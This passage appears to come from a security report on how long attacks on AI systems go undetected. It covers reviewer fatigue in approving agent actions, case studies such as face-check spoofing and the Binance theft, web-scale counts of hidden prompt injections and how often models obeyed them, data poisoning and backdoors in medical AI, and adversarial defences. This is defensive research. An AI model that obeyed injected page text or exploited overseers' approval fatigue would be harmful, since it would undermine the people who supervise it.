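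The effect also occurs in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

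A benefit office that tests its clerks on a batch of claims in which half are false would therefore overestimate the share of false claims they catch in their daily work. This mistake could be expensive, because halving that share doubles the expected loss before detection.

Researchers have had little success in preventing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

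### Approving an agent's actions

An agent that asks permission before it acts puts its user in much the same position as a baggage screener. Suppose it asks 60 times a day, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. The user would have to read for about 56 hours on average, spread over 167 working days, to find one harmful request. Every request before that is safe to approve, and approving it without reading gets the work done sooner. People in this position tend to stop reading the requests, which security specialists call approval fatigue.

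A long run of harmless approval requests also builds trust. Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that people relax their checks after an AI system has been right several times, so a later error can pass unnoticed. The agent usually writes the request, so if injected text is steering the agent, the user may be reading a sensible-sounding reason for a harmful action. The experiments on bags, scans and annotation did not involve agents, so they don't show how many requests a day a person can handle before attention fails.

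Asking less often should help. If the agent asked about only one action in 50 but always included the harmful one, the user would see it after about 200 requests instead of 10,000. But the designer has to decide in advance which actions are risky. A refund that is $175 too high looks routine and might never trigger a request.

### Whether better review can work

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argued that rules on human oversight assume abilities that people lack. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't do what the policies ask of them. In Green's view, such rules do harm as well, because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives the agency and its supplier somebody else to blame. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval,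 before it adopts a system. (Several laws already make oversight a duty.)

Much of the experimental evidence supports Green. Even after warnings and training, specialists could not reliably detect altered scans, and a 20-hour course did not stop doctors from following bad advice. In most of these experiments, a rule that only required a person to check the model's output before a decision would have satisfied a regulator but not prevented the errors.

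Better design can still improve performance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained to use AI. They again worked through six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

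An input that also fooled the other models would turn the light green, and the doctors might then trust the wrong answer more than they would have without the light.

Evidence from outside the model, such as an employer's tax filings or a patient's scan from last year, is harder to corrupt in this way. When Wang and colleagues showed radiologists the fake X-rays they had missed, each beside a real one, the radiologists identified more of them. The real X-ray came from a different patient, and the radiologists knew that one of the two was fake, so this result only indirectly supports checking old scans.

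A well-designed review could meet Green's demand for evidence. The benefit office could do what Evans and colleagues did and slip known false claims into the ordinary queue, rarely enough that clerks don't come to expect them. It could then replace the assumed 30% recognition rate with a measured one, at least for the kinds of forgery it included.

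## Case reports: attacks that ran for days, months or years

After a real attack, unlike after a test with planted false claims, investigators have to work out when the attack began and what the right answers were, often from incomplete records. In six cases, there is enough evidence to trace at least part of the path from the attacker's first move to containment. In two of them, both involving false faces, an AI system accepted something it should have rejected. In the other four, the known failures were in the accounts and software around the models.

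### False faces in Shanghai and Nanjing

From 2018, two people in Shanghai used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices. China's tax authority uses official invoices to track payments. The government platform they attacked used face recognition to check its users. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal details and high-resolution photographs on an online black market and turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded and blinked. The platform accepted the videos as live users. Shanghai prosecutors said in a January 2021 notice that the pair had faced prosecution.

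The fraud could therefore have lasted up to three years. The South China Morning Post doesn't report when the authorities became suspicious or who alerted them. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the pair were active for less than two years, which is possible if they stopped well before the prosecution.

Accounts of the case also disagree about the money. South China Morning Post gives 500 million yuan as the value of the fake invoices. Biometric Update, which took its figure from that story, reports that the pair "netted" that amount, or $76.2 million. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, says they fraudulently collected $77 million. The South China Morning Post version is more plausible. It is the closest of the three to the evidence, because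 it draws on a Chinese state newspaper's account of what the prosecutors said. Also, someone who sells a fake invoice, which records a sale that never took place, normally earns a fee rather than the amount printed on it. If clients had paid 2% of the face value, for example, the pair would have taken 10 million yuan. The state's loss would be the tax that the clients avoided. None of the three accounts gives the fees or the tax avoided.

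Each accepted video would have looked like an ordinary sign-in, so nobody could have told from the face check that it was failing. The attack was probably easier to detect from the invoices, since a company with no real business was billing large sums. But few people had a reason to complain. The clients got what they paid for, and the people in the photographs may never have learned that somebody had used their faces.

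The model mistook a recording for a live person, and the software around it had no effective way to tell that the video hadn't come from the phone's camera. The face comparison may have worked perfectly, because the face in the video did belong to the person named. AVID files the case under adversarial examples, but nothing in the three accounts suggests that the pair calculated tiny changes to an image as laboratory researchers do. They may not have needed much skill, since Biometric Update notes that online services offered to defeat face checks for 30 to 250 yuan (about $5 to $38).

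A man in Nanjing also got past a face check, but he gained little. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* reports that he bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, a little over $2,000, and was sentenced to four and a half years. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, doesn't give dates or identify who noticed the thefts.

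The two frauds exploited similar weaknesses, so the quality of the face check can't explain the difference in scale. In Nanjing, a successful attack opened one person's account. The thief could take only the money in it, and the owner could see that it was missing. In Shanghai, a successful attack let the attackers create official documents, and there was no account holder to notice missing money. The possible loss from a fooled face check therefore depends on what the check gives access to.

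### Binance: months of preparation, four hours of theft

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The first sign of trouble had come in June, when an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets searched online for an AI coding tool to install and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. According to Binance's initial report (2026), its security staff detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials.

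That would normally close such a case, but even after the engineer got a new laptop, the attackers still knew what he did and who his colleagues were. Their return was hard to predict at the time. Binance reports that it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, more than one a week, and nobody can tell on the day an attack fails whether it is the start of a longer campaign.

In September the attackers approached a second engineer through a real job-hunting site. The engineer had two interviews for a fake job and, near the end of the second, downloaded a test assignment onto his work computer (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). The assignment contained malicious code that the computer's security software did not detect.

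An employee who became suspicious at this point might have been reluctant to report it. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, points out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that doing so would mean admitting to using a company laptop to interview for another job. Segal has no information that this delayed detection at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. Binance seems to have taken a more punitive approach. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), the company later ran a simulated attack on its staff and gave the seven people who fell for it a serious warning, telling them that another failure could get them fired. Such warnings may make people more careful, but they also give the next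 victim a reason not to report an attack.

On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One of them was the engineer from June, whose new computer held a token, a kind of digital pass, that allowed its holder to install software on Binance's servers. The attackers had this access for nine days, and none of the published accounts mentions an alarm during that time.

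On 29 October, the attackers worked from the other wallet engineer's computer between 17:15 and 19:56, using the stolen credentials to reach the internal service that signs transfers. They began moving the money at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and transfers of two other currencies had also begun.

Binance's staff then received an internal alert about large transfers. The company doesn't say when, but in its account the alert came before the loss of 18,270 bitcoin. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that bitcoin had not fallen below $60,000 since July, so about $1.1 billion or more probably left after the alert.

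Binance suspended withdrawals, but this could not stop all the transfers. The attackers had used a feature of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, to authorise their own program to move funds from a Binance wallet. The authorisation was recorded on Ethereum, outside Binance's withdrawal system, so it remained in force. Cancelling it took time because Binance, for security, kept no single key that could sign the cancellation. Staff had to work out a new procedure while the theft continued.

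The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, three hours and 51 minutes after the first, though the attackers had submitted it earlier. Binance cancelled the authorisation at 00:10. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, likewise reports that the thefts continued for nearly four hours. EconoTimes reports that the company announced the return of customer withdrawals on 26 November, four weeks after the theft.

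Binance puts the total at $6.34 billion, of which it and its partners had frozen or intercepted $2.85 billion by 3 November. That left the attackers with about $3.5 billion. Binance says it will cover that loss itself. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

The attackers took nothing for months and then took an average of $27 million a minute, whereas losses to a fraud ring at a benefit office would build up steadily. If Binance had found the attackers on any of the nine days after 20 October, it might have lost nothing. Once the transfers began, a response that most organisations would consider quick was too slow.

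### How much the AI tool contributed

In Binance's account, the AI tool helped the hackers reach two engineers' computers. They got to the exchange's wallets nine days later, using stolen credentials and a token with overly broad permissions. Some coverage gave the tool a bigger role than the evidence supports. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the hackers used it to take control of the wallets.

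Segal considers the AI tool the only new element. The other steps were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. In Segal's words, "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. Still, the list matches what Binance has published.

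The published accounts don't make clear what the tool did. The attackers may have tricked its model into an action that its designers had forbidden, which would be an error by the model. Or they may have used the second engineer's access to a tool that could reach too many machines. The model would then have worked as designed, and the permissions would be at fault.

Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said that overly broad access, granted when the company introduced internal AI tools, may have contributed to the theft, according to InternetUA, which cites Yahoo Finance. The final technical cause was still unknown. EconoTimes reports that Binance had loosened some permissions during its AI push and was tightening them again. If this is right, loosening access to make the AI tools useful did more damage than any error by the model.

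The theft might have succeeded even without the tool, since an intruder inside a company's network usually has other ways to get from one computer to the next. Another route might have been slower or set off an alarm. Outside investigators may be able to judge this better, because the main account so far comes from Binance, which lost the money and is withholding some technical details. That account has already changed once. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, pointed to one engineer's laptop. The longer chain of events, including the fake interview and the AI tool, emerged four days later.

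### Stolen access to a chatbot

Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, answers questions from visitors to business websites. It also connects to each business's other systems, especially Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. Drift held tokens that let it into these systems without a password, and in 2025 attackers stole the tokens.

Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the attack to March 2025, when the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The attackers explored Salesloft's systems until June. At some point they entered Drift's cloud account and took the tokens. Google's threat-intelligence team found that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and access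 keys. More than 700 organisations may have been affected.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, about five months after the first intrusion and 12 days after the first known theft of customers' data. But on 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for other services, including email. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

Customers were unlikely to notice the attack because the requests used valid tokens from a product they had chosen to connect. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with a large security staff, learned of the problem on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it. It found that attackers had copied its data between 12 and 17 August. The stolen data included 104 Cloudflare access tokens, which the company replaced.

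Investigators found no sign that the chatbot's model made a mistake. The attackers would have got the same data even if Drift had answered every visitor correctly. The AI product mattered because hundreds of companies had given one supplier access to their records. There is no reliable total for the loss, and a copied password can cause harm long after someone cancels the token that exposed it.

### Hijacked AI computing clusters

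The security company Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to a series of attacks on Ray, free software that spreads AI work across many computers. Ray runs jobs for anyone who can reach its control interface. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, regards this as a design choice because operators are supposed to keep Ray inside a protected network, but many left it open to the internet. When researchers reported the missing access check in 2023, Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability, so some security scanners did not warn about it.

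In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and had access to passwords, tokens and, in some cases, the models themselves. Oligo dated the earliest activity to September 2023, nearly seven months before the report. That date is less certain than the dates from Binance because it rests partly on internet records showing when a compromised machine first became reachable.

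An outside company found the attacks, although the operators were paying for the stolen computing time. One likely reason the operators didn't find them first is that AI clusters are meant to be busy. Sudden overnight activity that would look suspicious on an office computer looks normal in a cluster that trains models.

Publicity did not stop the attacks either. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign that exploited the same weakness and may have begun in September 2024. By then Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. Some of these servers may not have been vulnerable, and Oligo sells security software, but the growth suggests that new users were setting up Ray faster than existing users were securing it.

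The attackers exploited the software that runs the models, so they did not need to fool any model. They could have done worse than mining by changing a model's training data or weights, and the resulting errors would have continued after the mining software was removed. Oligo warned of this possibility but did not show that anyone had done it. An operator who found only the mining would have had little reason to check for such changes.

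### Found within hours, by luck

LiteLLM is a widely used software library that lets a program call models from many suppliers in the same way. Programs that use it often hold valuable access keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. These versions collected passwords and keys from any computer that installed them.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the forecasting company FutureSearch, discovered the attack the same day because a mistake in the malicious code made it launch copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory. PyPI then blocked the tampered versions. Published estimates of how long people could download them range from about 40 minutes to about three hours.

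This short attack had started earlier, on 19 March, when the attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner through which they then obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Counted from that date, the compromise lasted five days. It also continued after the library was removed, because stolen keys work until their owners replace them. About a week later Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the attack had affected it.

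The attack was discovered quickly because the attackers' careless code froze McMahon's computer, not because a monitoring system detected it. No model made an error in this case. If the attackers had written their code more carefully, the tampered versions might have stayed available for days.

### Attacks that leave no report

Known cases give a distorted picture of how long attacks last, because undetected attacks produce no prosecutions, company statements or investigations. Suppose attackers start 200 attacks on the same day. Half are clumsy, and the victims find all of these within a week. The other half are quiet, and each has a 10% chance of discovery in any year. After two years, the victims have found all 100 clumsy attacks and about 19 quiet ones. About 84% of these 119 known cases lasted less than a week, but about 81 of the original 200 attacks are still running.

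Publicity biases the record in the opposite direction, because long or expensive attacks get more coverage. The six cases here were chosen partly for their length or their contrast, so their average duration would be meaningless. Surveys that report average dwell times cover more cases but also omit attacks that were never detected.

The kind of attack also affects whether anyone finds out. Missing cryptocurrency and frozen computers are obvious, but when a benefit office approves a false claim, the claimant has no reason to complain and the office closes the file. None of the six cases involves an invisible change to an image or a backdoor in a model. This fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that criminals mostly use simpler methods, and the attacks on Binance and Drift show how much they can do with stolen credentials. But subtler attacks might also have gone unnoticed because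 staff put a model's odd decisions down to ordinary error, and we can't tell from case reports which explanation is right.

Several of the dates below are estimates, and the start is the earliest compromise that investigators have identified.

| Case | Start | Detection | Containment | Known loss | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax invoices | 2018 | Before January 2021; finder not named | Probably by the prosecution | Invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan; actual loss unknown | The model took a video for a live person, and the software accepted a false camera feed |
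| Nanjing face-swap theft | Not given | Not given | Not given | 15,996 yuan from 23 accounts | The face check accepted a swapped face |
| Binance | June 2026; the infection that led to the theft came in September | 29 October, by an internal alert after the first transfers | 30 October, about four hours after the first transfer | $6.34 billion, of which $2.85 billion was frozen | Credentials and permissions; the AI tool's exact part is unknown |
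| Salesloft Drift | March 2025 | By 20 August 2025; many customers learned from their suppliers | 20 August for Salesforce tokens, later for other services | Data from possibly more than 700 organisations | Stolen tokens; no sign of a model error |
| ShadowRay, first campaign | About September 2023 | Early 2024, by Oligo | Incomplete; a second campaign used the same opening | Computing time and credentials from hundreds of clusters | A control interface left open to the internet |
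| LiteLLM | 19 March 2026 at the scanner, 24 March in the library | 24 March, by a user whose computer froze | The same day for the library, later for stolen keys | Passwords and keys; total unknown | Stolen publishing credentials |

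## Counts and surveys: how common attacks are and how long they last

Measuring how common attacks are requires counting both the attacks and the systems or decisions that attackers could have targeted. Nobody has either number for most attacks on AI. Indirect prompt injection on public web pages is an exception, because researchers can search for the injected text.

### Injections on the public web

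Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections in the pages and in the headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The team reviewed all 31,206 matches, many of which came from harmless sources such as tutorials about prompt injection, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

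Only the Common Crawl results can give a rate, because the team used the other two services just to find more examples. Common Crawl contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in every 124,000. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites searched. A single site can add hundreds of pages to the count, and 54 standard wordings made up 95% of all the injections.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person reading the page. Most of the others had disappeared before the team could check them, and the team confirmed only 236 as visible. Just over half of all the injections were in headers, which an AI system may never receive if it works from a page's text.

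Hidden instructions sound sinister, but site owners had placed most of them on their own sites. In Common Crawl, 80.6% came from the site's operator, 17.6% from outside contributors such as people posting job adverts, and 1.8% from users' comments. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems or spoil their output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
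| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose bots, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI system's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class the first group as offensive, but nearly all of it consists of instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers. The main targets were bots that copy content from websites. A site owner who plants such text may see it as self-defence, so the 8,894 can't be read as a count of criminal attacks. Injections like those in the laboratory experiments were rare, and only 48 promoted a job candidate.

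Many injections had been online for a long time. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the affected Common Crawl pages, and 65.8% of those copies already carried an injection. The share was 77.3% for copies six months old and 93.1% for copies three months old. These figures cover only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they leave out injections removed before then. When the team revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone.

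An injection does harm only if it reaches an AI system that obeys it and can do something damaging as a result, so it can stay on a page for a year without harming anyone. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article.

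Some of the low rates make the models look safer than they are. When models received the server's full response, they followed the injected instructions only 0.2% of the time, but they failed to produce a usable summary in 25.8% of runs because the input was too long for some models. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, so it can't show what an agent with access to email or money would have done.

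The search could find only known phrases in text, mostly in English. It would have missed instructions inside images, as well as pages that show an injection only to AI visitors. It would also have missed most attacks like those in the Amazon benchmark, because a false statement of fact can be made without any of those phrases. The search covered only the public web, so it would not have included a letter that a claimant uploads to the benefit office.

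Google also searched Common Crawl and found a similar mixture of pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep bots away. It found a few injections that tried to steal data or delete files, most of them apparently experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be small in absolute terms, such as from 50 to 66. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI systems become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

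### Incident databases

Broader counts usually rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples, collects published accounts of harm or near harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. They note that media reports generally lack the detail needed to understand a technical failure. Developers and operators could supply that detail, but only 5.8% of new incidents have included a response from them since the database began recording responses in 2023. It can therefore be impossible to tell from an entry whether an attacker caused the failure.

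*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the database with a more complete record: the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads must file within ten days. The team, which includes the database's founder, Sean McGregor, used each source separately to sort months into six phases, such as "no evidenced occurrence" and "rapid expansion".

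The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement, so the standard measure, Cohen's kappa, is

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.06,

where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The monthly numbers of incidents and collisions were also only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for late news reports raised this to 0.20 at most, which could still be due to chance. In 54% of months the database had no incident at all, although California recorded at least one collision every month. (The paper counts 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

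Some of the mismatch is expected, because companies have to report collisions that no journalist would write about. The comparison shows that rises and falls in the database's counts are a poor guide to how often self-driving cars crash, but it doesn't show that the database misses serious accidents. The counts are probably an even worse guide to how often attacks happen, because attacks, unlike crashes, seldom have witnesses.

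Incident counts also depend on how much people use a technology. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per mile driven appeared to fall, though the fall could be due to chance. For most AI systems, no one knows the equivalent of miles driven, such as how many claims scoring models decide each year.

The AI Incident Tracker from MIT uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database, so it isn't an independent count. According to the tracker, the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Around half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices.

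Many of the intentional incidents are frauds and scams in which people used AI against other people, not attacks on AI systems. The large number of deepfake reports also lowers every other category's share of incidents. If robustness failures stayed at 30 a year while total incidents rose from 100 to 300, their share would fall from 30% to 10% without any model becoming more reliable. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the data and that its trends are only indicative.

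Such warnings are easily lost. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study".

### Surveys of organisations

Surveys can uncover attacks that never reached the news. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of organisations had suffered a breach targeting their AI models or applications, up from 13% in IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025). In the 2025 report, 97% of the affected organisations said they lacked proper access controls for their AI systems.

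IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports on a survey of 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Its results therefore do not show that attackers breach the AI systems of one in five organisations overall. If 30% of all organisations had a breach in a year, for example, and a fifth of those breaches involved an attack on AI, 6% of all organisations would be affected.

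The sample covered 17 industries in 16 countries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, carried out the survey, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it and analysed the results. The rise from 13% to over 20% may mean that attackers are more interested in AI, or that more of the organisations had AI systems to attack. A breach of an AI application can also be a data theft in which the model makes no error.

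The "one in four" in IBM's headline refers to breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malicious software, whether or not they were attacking an AI system.

HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells protection for AI systems, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. It says agents accounted for more than one in eight reported AI breaches. This figure is a share of breaches, so it doesn't show how many organisations had a breach or how risky agents are compared with other AI systems.

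NHI Mgmt Group's summary of the survey, *Agentic AI breach risk is rising fast, but are controls keeping up?*, reports that 31% of the organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year. Even if everyone else answered correctly, the true share of affected organisations in this sample could therefore be up to 31 percentage points higher than the share that reported a breach. An organisation that can't tell whether it was breached is also unlikely to know how long a breach lasted.

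### How long intruders stay

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant's investigations for its clients, which cover intrusions of all kinds, not just attacks on AI. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for cases investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant thinks the overall median rose because it handled more of these long cases, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean organisations became slower to notice a given kind of attack.

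The organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, heard from an outsider in 34%, and heard from the attackers in the remaining 14%. Much of that 14% is ransomware, because attackers who want a ransom have to reveal themselves to demand payment. Organisations first learned of the attack this way in 44% of ransomware cases. A fraud ring at a benefit office has a strong reason to stay hidden, so the 14-day median probably underestimates how long its attack would last.

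Organisations may find intrusions sooner through their own monitoring than through outside reports. An article on longform.social gives median dwell times of nine days for intrusions found internally and 25 days for those reported by outsiders. These figures are second-hand, and the difference doesn't prove that internal monitoring saves 16 days, because the intrusions that organisations miss may be harder to detect.

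Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, stayed much longer, for an average of 393 days. Attackers install it on equipment such as network devices, which ordinary security software can't monitor. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they have lost the records of the first ten months, including those showing how the attacker got in. If an intruder had altered the benefit office's scoring model at the start of that period, staff might not be able to tell which decisions to reopen.

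IBM's survey gives a far longer typical detection time than Mandiant does. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the mean time to identify a breach at 183 days, with another 64 days to contain it. A few very long cases can raise a mean without affecting the median, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If nine intrusions lasted 14 days each, the tenth would have to last more than four and a half years to bring the mean up to 183 days. The samples also differ, since IBM's survey covers organisations that lost data, while Mandiant's figures come from targeted attacks that its own staff investigated.

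In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that the company does not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures. Most of Kutscher's examples involve attackers using AI as a tool, such as malicious software that checked infected machines for AI programs and used them to search for files. These statements are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers made a model err, which an investigation into stolen data might not examine.

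### Estimates for poisoned medical AI

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found that sophisticated attackers stay in healthcare systems for a long time, but its sample of campaigns was small. It also maps the techniques used against hospitals onto clinical AI systems, and cautions that the same technique may not have the same impact there. Hospitals would need a separate figure for how long data poisoning causes harm, because a poisoned model can keep making errors long after the attacker has left.

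*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific estimate, which is that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months and can take years. The researchers reviewed 41 security studies, constructed eight hypothetical attacks and used expert judgement to estimate how long each would go unnoticed. No hospital recorded these delays, and the researchers state that the time frames are projections for planning, not empirical findings.

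In one scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to the million that a hospital uses to retrain a model for detecting pneumonia. The model then misses the disease more often in certain groups of patients. Doctors might not suspect an attack, because the errors would look like existing health inequalities. Privacy rules could also make it harder to compare records across patients and hospitals. These are good reasons to expect detection to take a long time, but we can't tell from them whether it would take six months or three years.

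The headline range of 6 to 12 months doesn't fit most of the scenarios either. Only two of the eight have that estimate. The estimate is 3 to 6 months for a poisoned scheduling agent and more than a year for the other five, including 3 to 5 years for tampering with organ allocation. Elsewhere in the paper, Abtahi and colleagues give 6 to 24 months for a backdoored system that passes its initial tests. They rate their confidence as medium for five of the scenarios and low for three, and none of the eight is based on a documented attack whose start and discovery could be dated.

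## Evaluations of measures that block attacks

If a defence blocks an attack at the start, nobody has to detect it, and there are no wrong decisions to reopen. Some defences against crafted inputs come with mathematical proofs. The evidence for ordinary security controls comes mostly from incidents at organisations that lacked them.

### Training on crafted inputs

Many early defences against crafted inputs failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one team got past ten methods of detecting such inputs and another defeated 13 defences. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, has held up better. The developer repeats four steps:

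1. Take a batch of training pictures with correct labels.
2. For each picture, search for the change within a fixed limit, e, that most increases the model's error.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that it labels the altered pictures correctly.
4. Search again, because the changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

The aim is to find the weights that minimise

the average over all pictures of [the largest error that any change up to e can cause].

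A simple linear model shows why adversarial training works and why it reduces accuracy. Suppose a faint pattern moves a pixel by 0.01, on average, towards the right answer. An attacker who can move the pixel by 0.02 can make it favour the wrong answer instead. Ordinary training keeps the pattern because it helps on untouched pictures, but adversarial training reduces its weight because the pattern does more harm than good in the worst case. The model loses the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues identified, along with the accuracy those patterns provided.

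That loss can outweigh the benefit. Suppose adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the benefit office's model from 96% to 92% on 1,200 honest claims a day. The office would make 48 more mistakes a day to stop a fraud ring that gets 12 false claims approved. Adversarial training also takes much more computing. If each search takes ten steps, every picture needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one.

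The protection is also incomplete, since the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 30% accuracy. The training prepares a model only for the kinds of change the developer searched for, so a model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody puts a sticker on the object.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that no small change, however clever, will alter the model's answer. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, that answer stays the same for any change smaller than

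radius = (s/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB)).

Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is the probability that it gets the next most common. The inverse normal function, z, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a change to the input moves the noisy copies straight towards the boundary between the two answers. A change of length r shifts every copy by r/s standard deviations, which in this case lowers z(pA) by r/s and raises z(pB) by the same amount. The answers tie when r/s equals half the original gap between z(pA) and z(pB). In the example, a change of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, just enough to bring 90% down to 50%.

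This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel greyscale image, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change every pixel by 0.0064. The invisible attack changed every pixel by 0.02, which gives a length of 2, about three times the radius. A sticker that turns a white patch of 10 by 10 pixels black has a length of 10.

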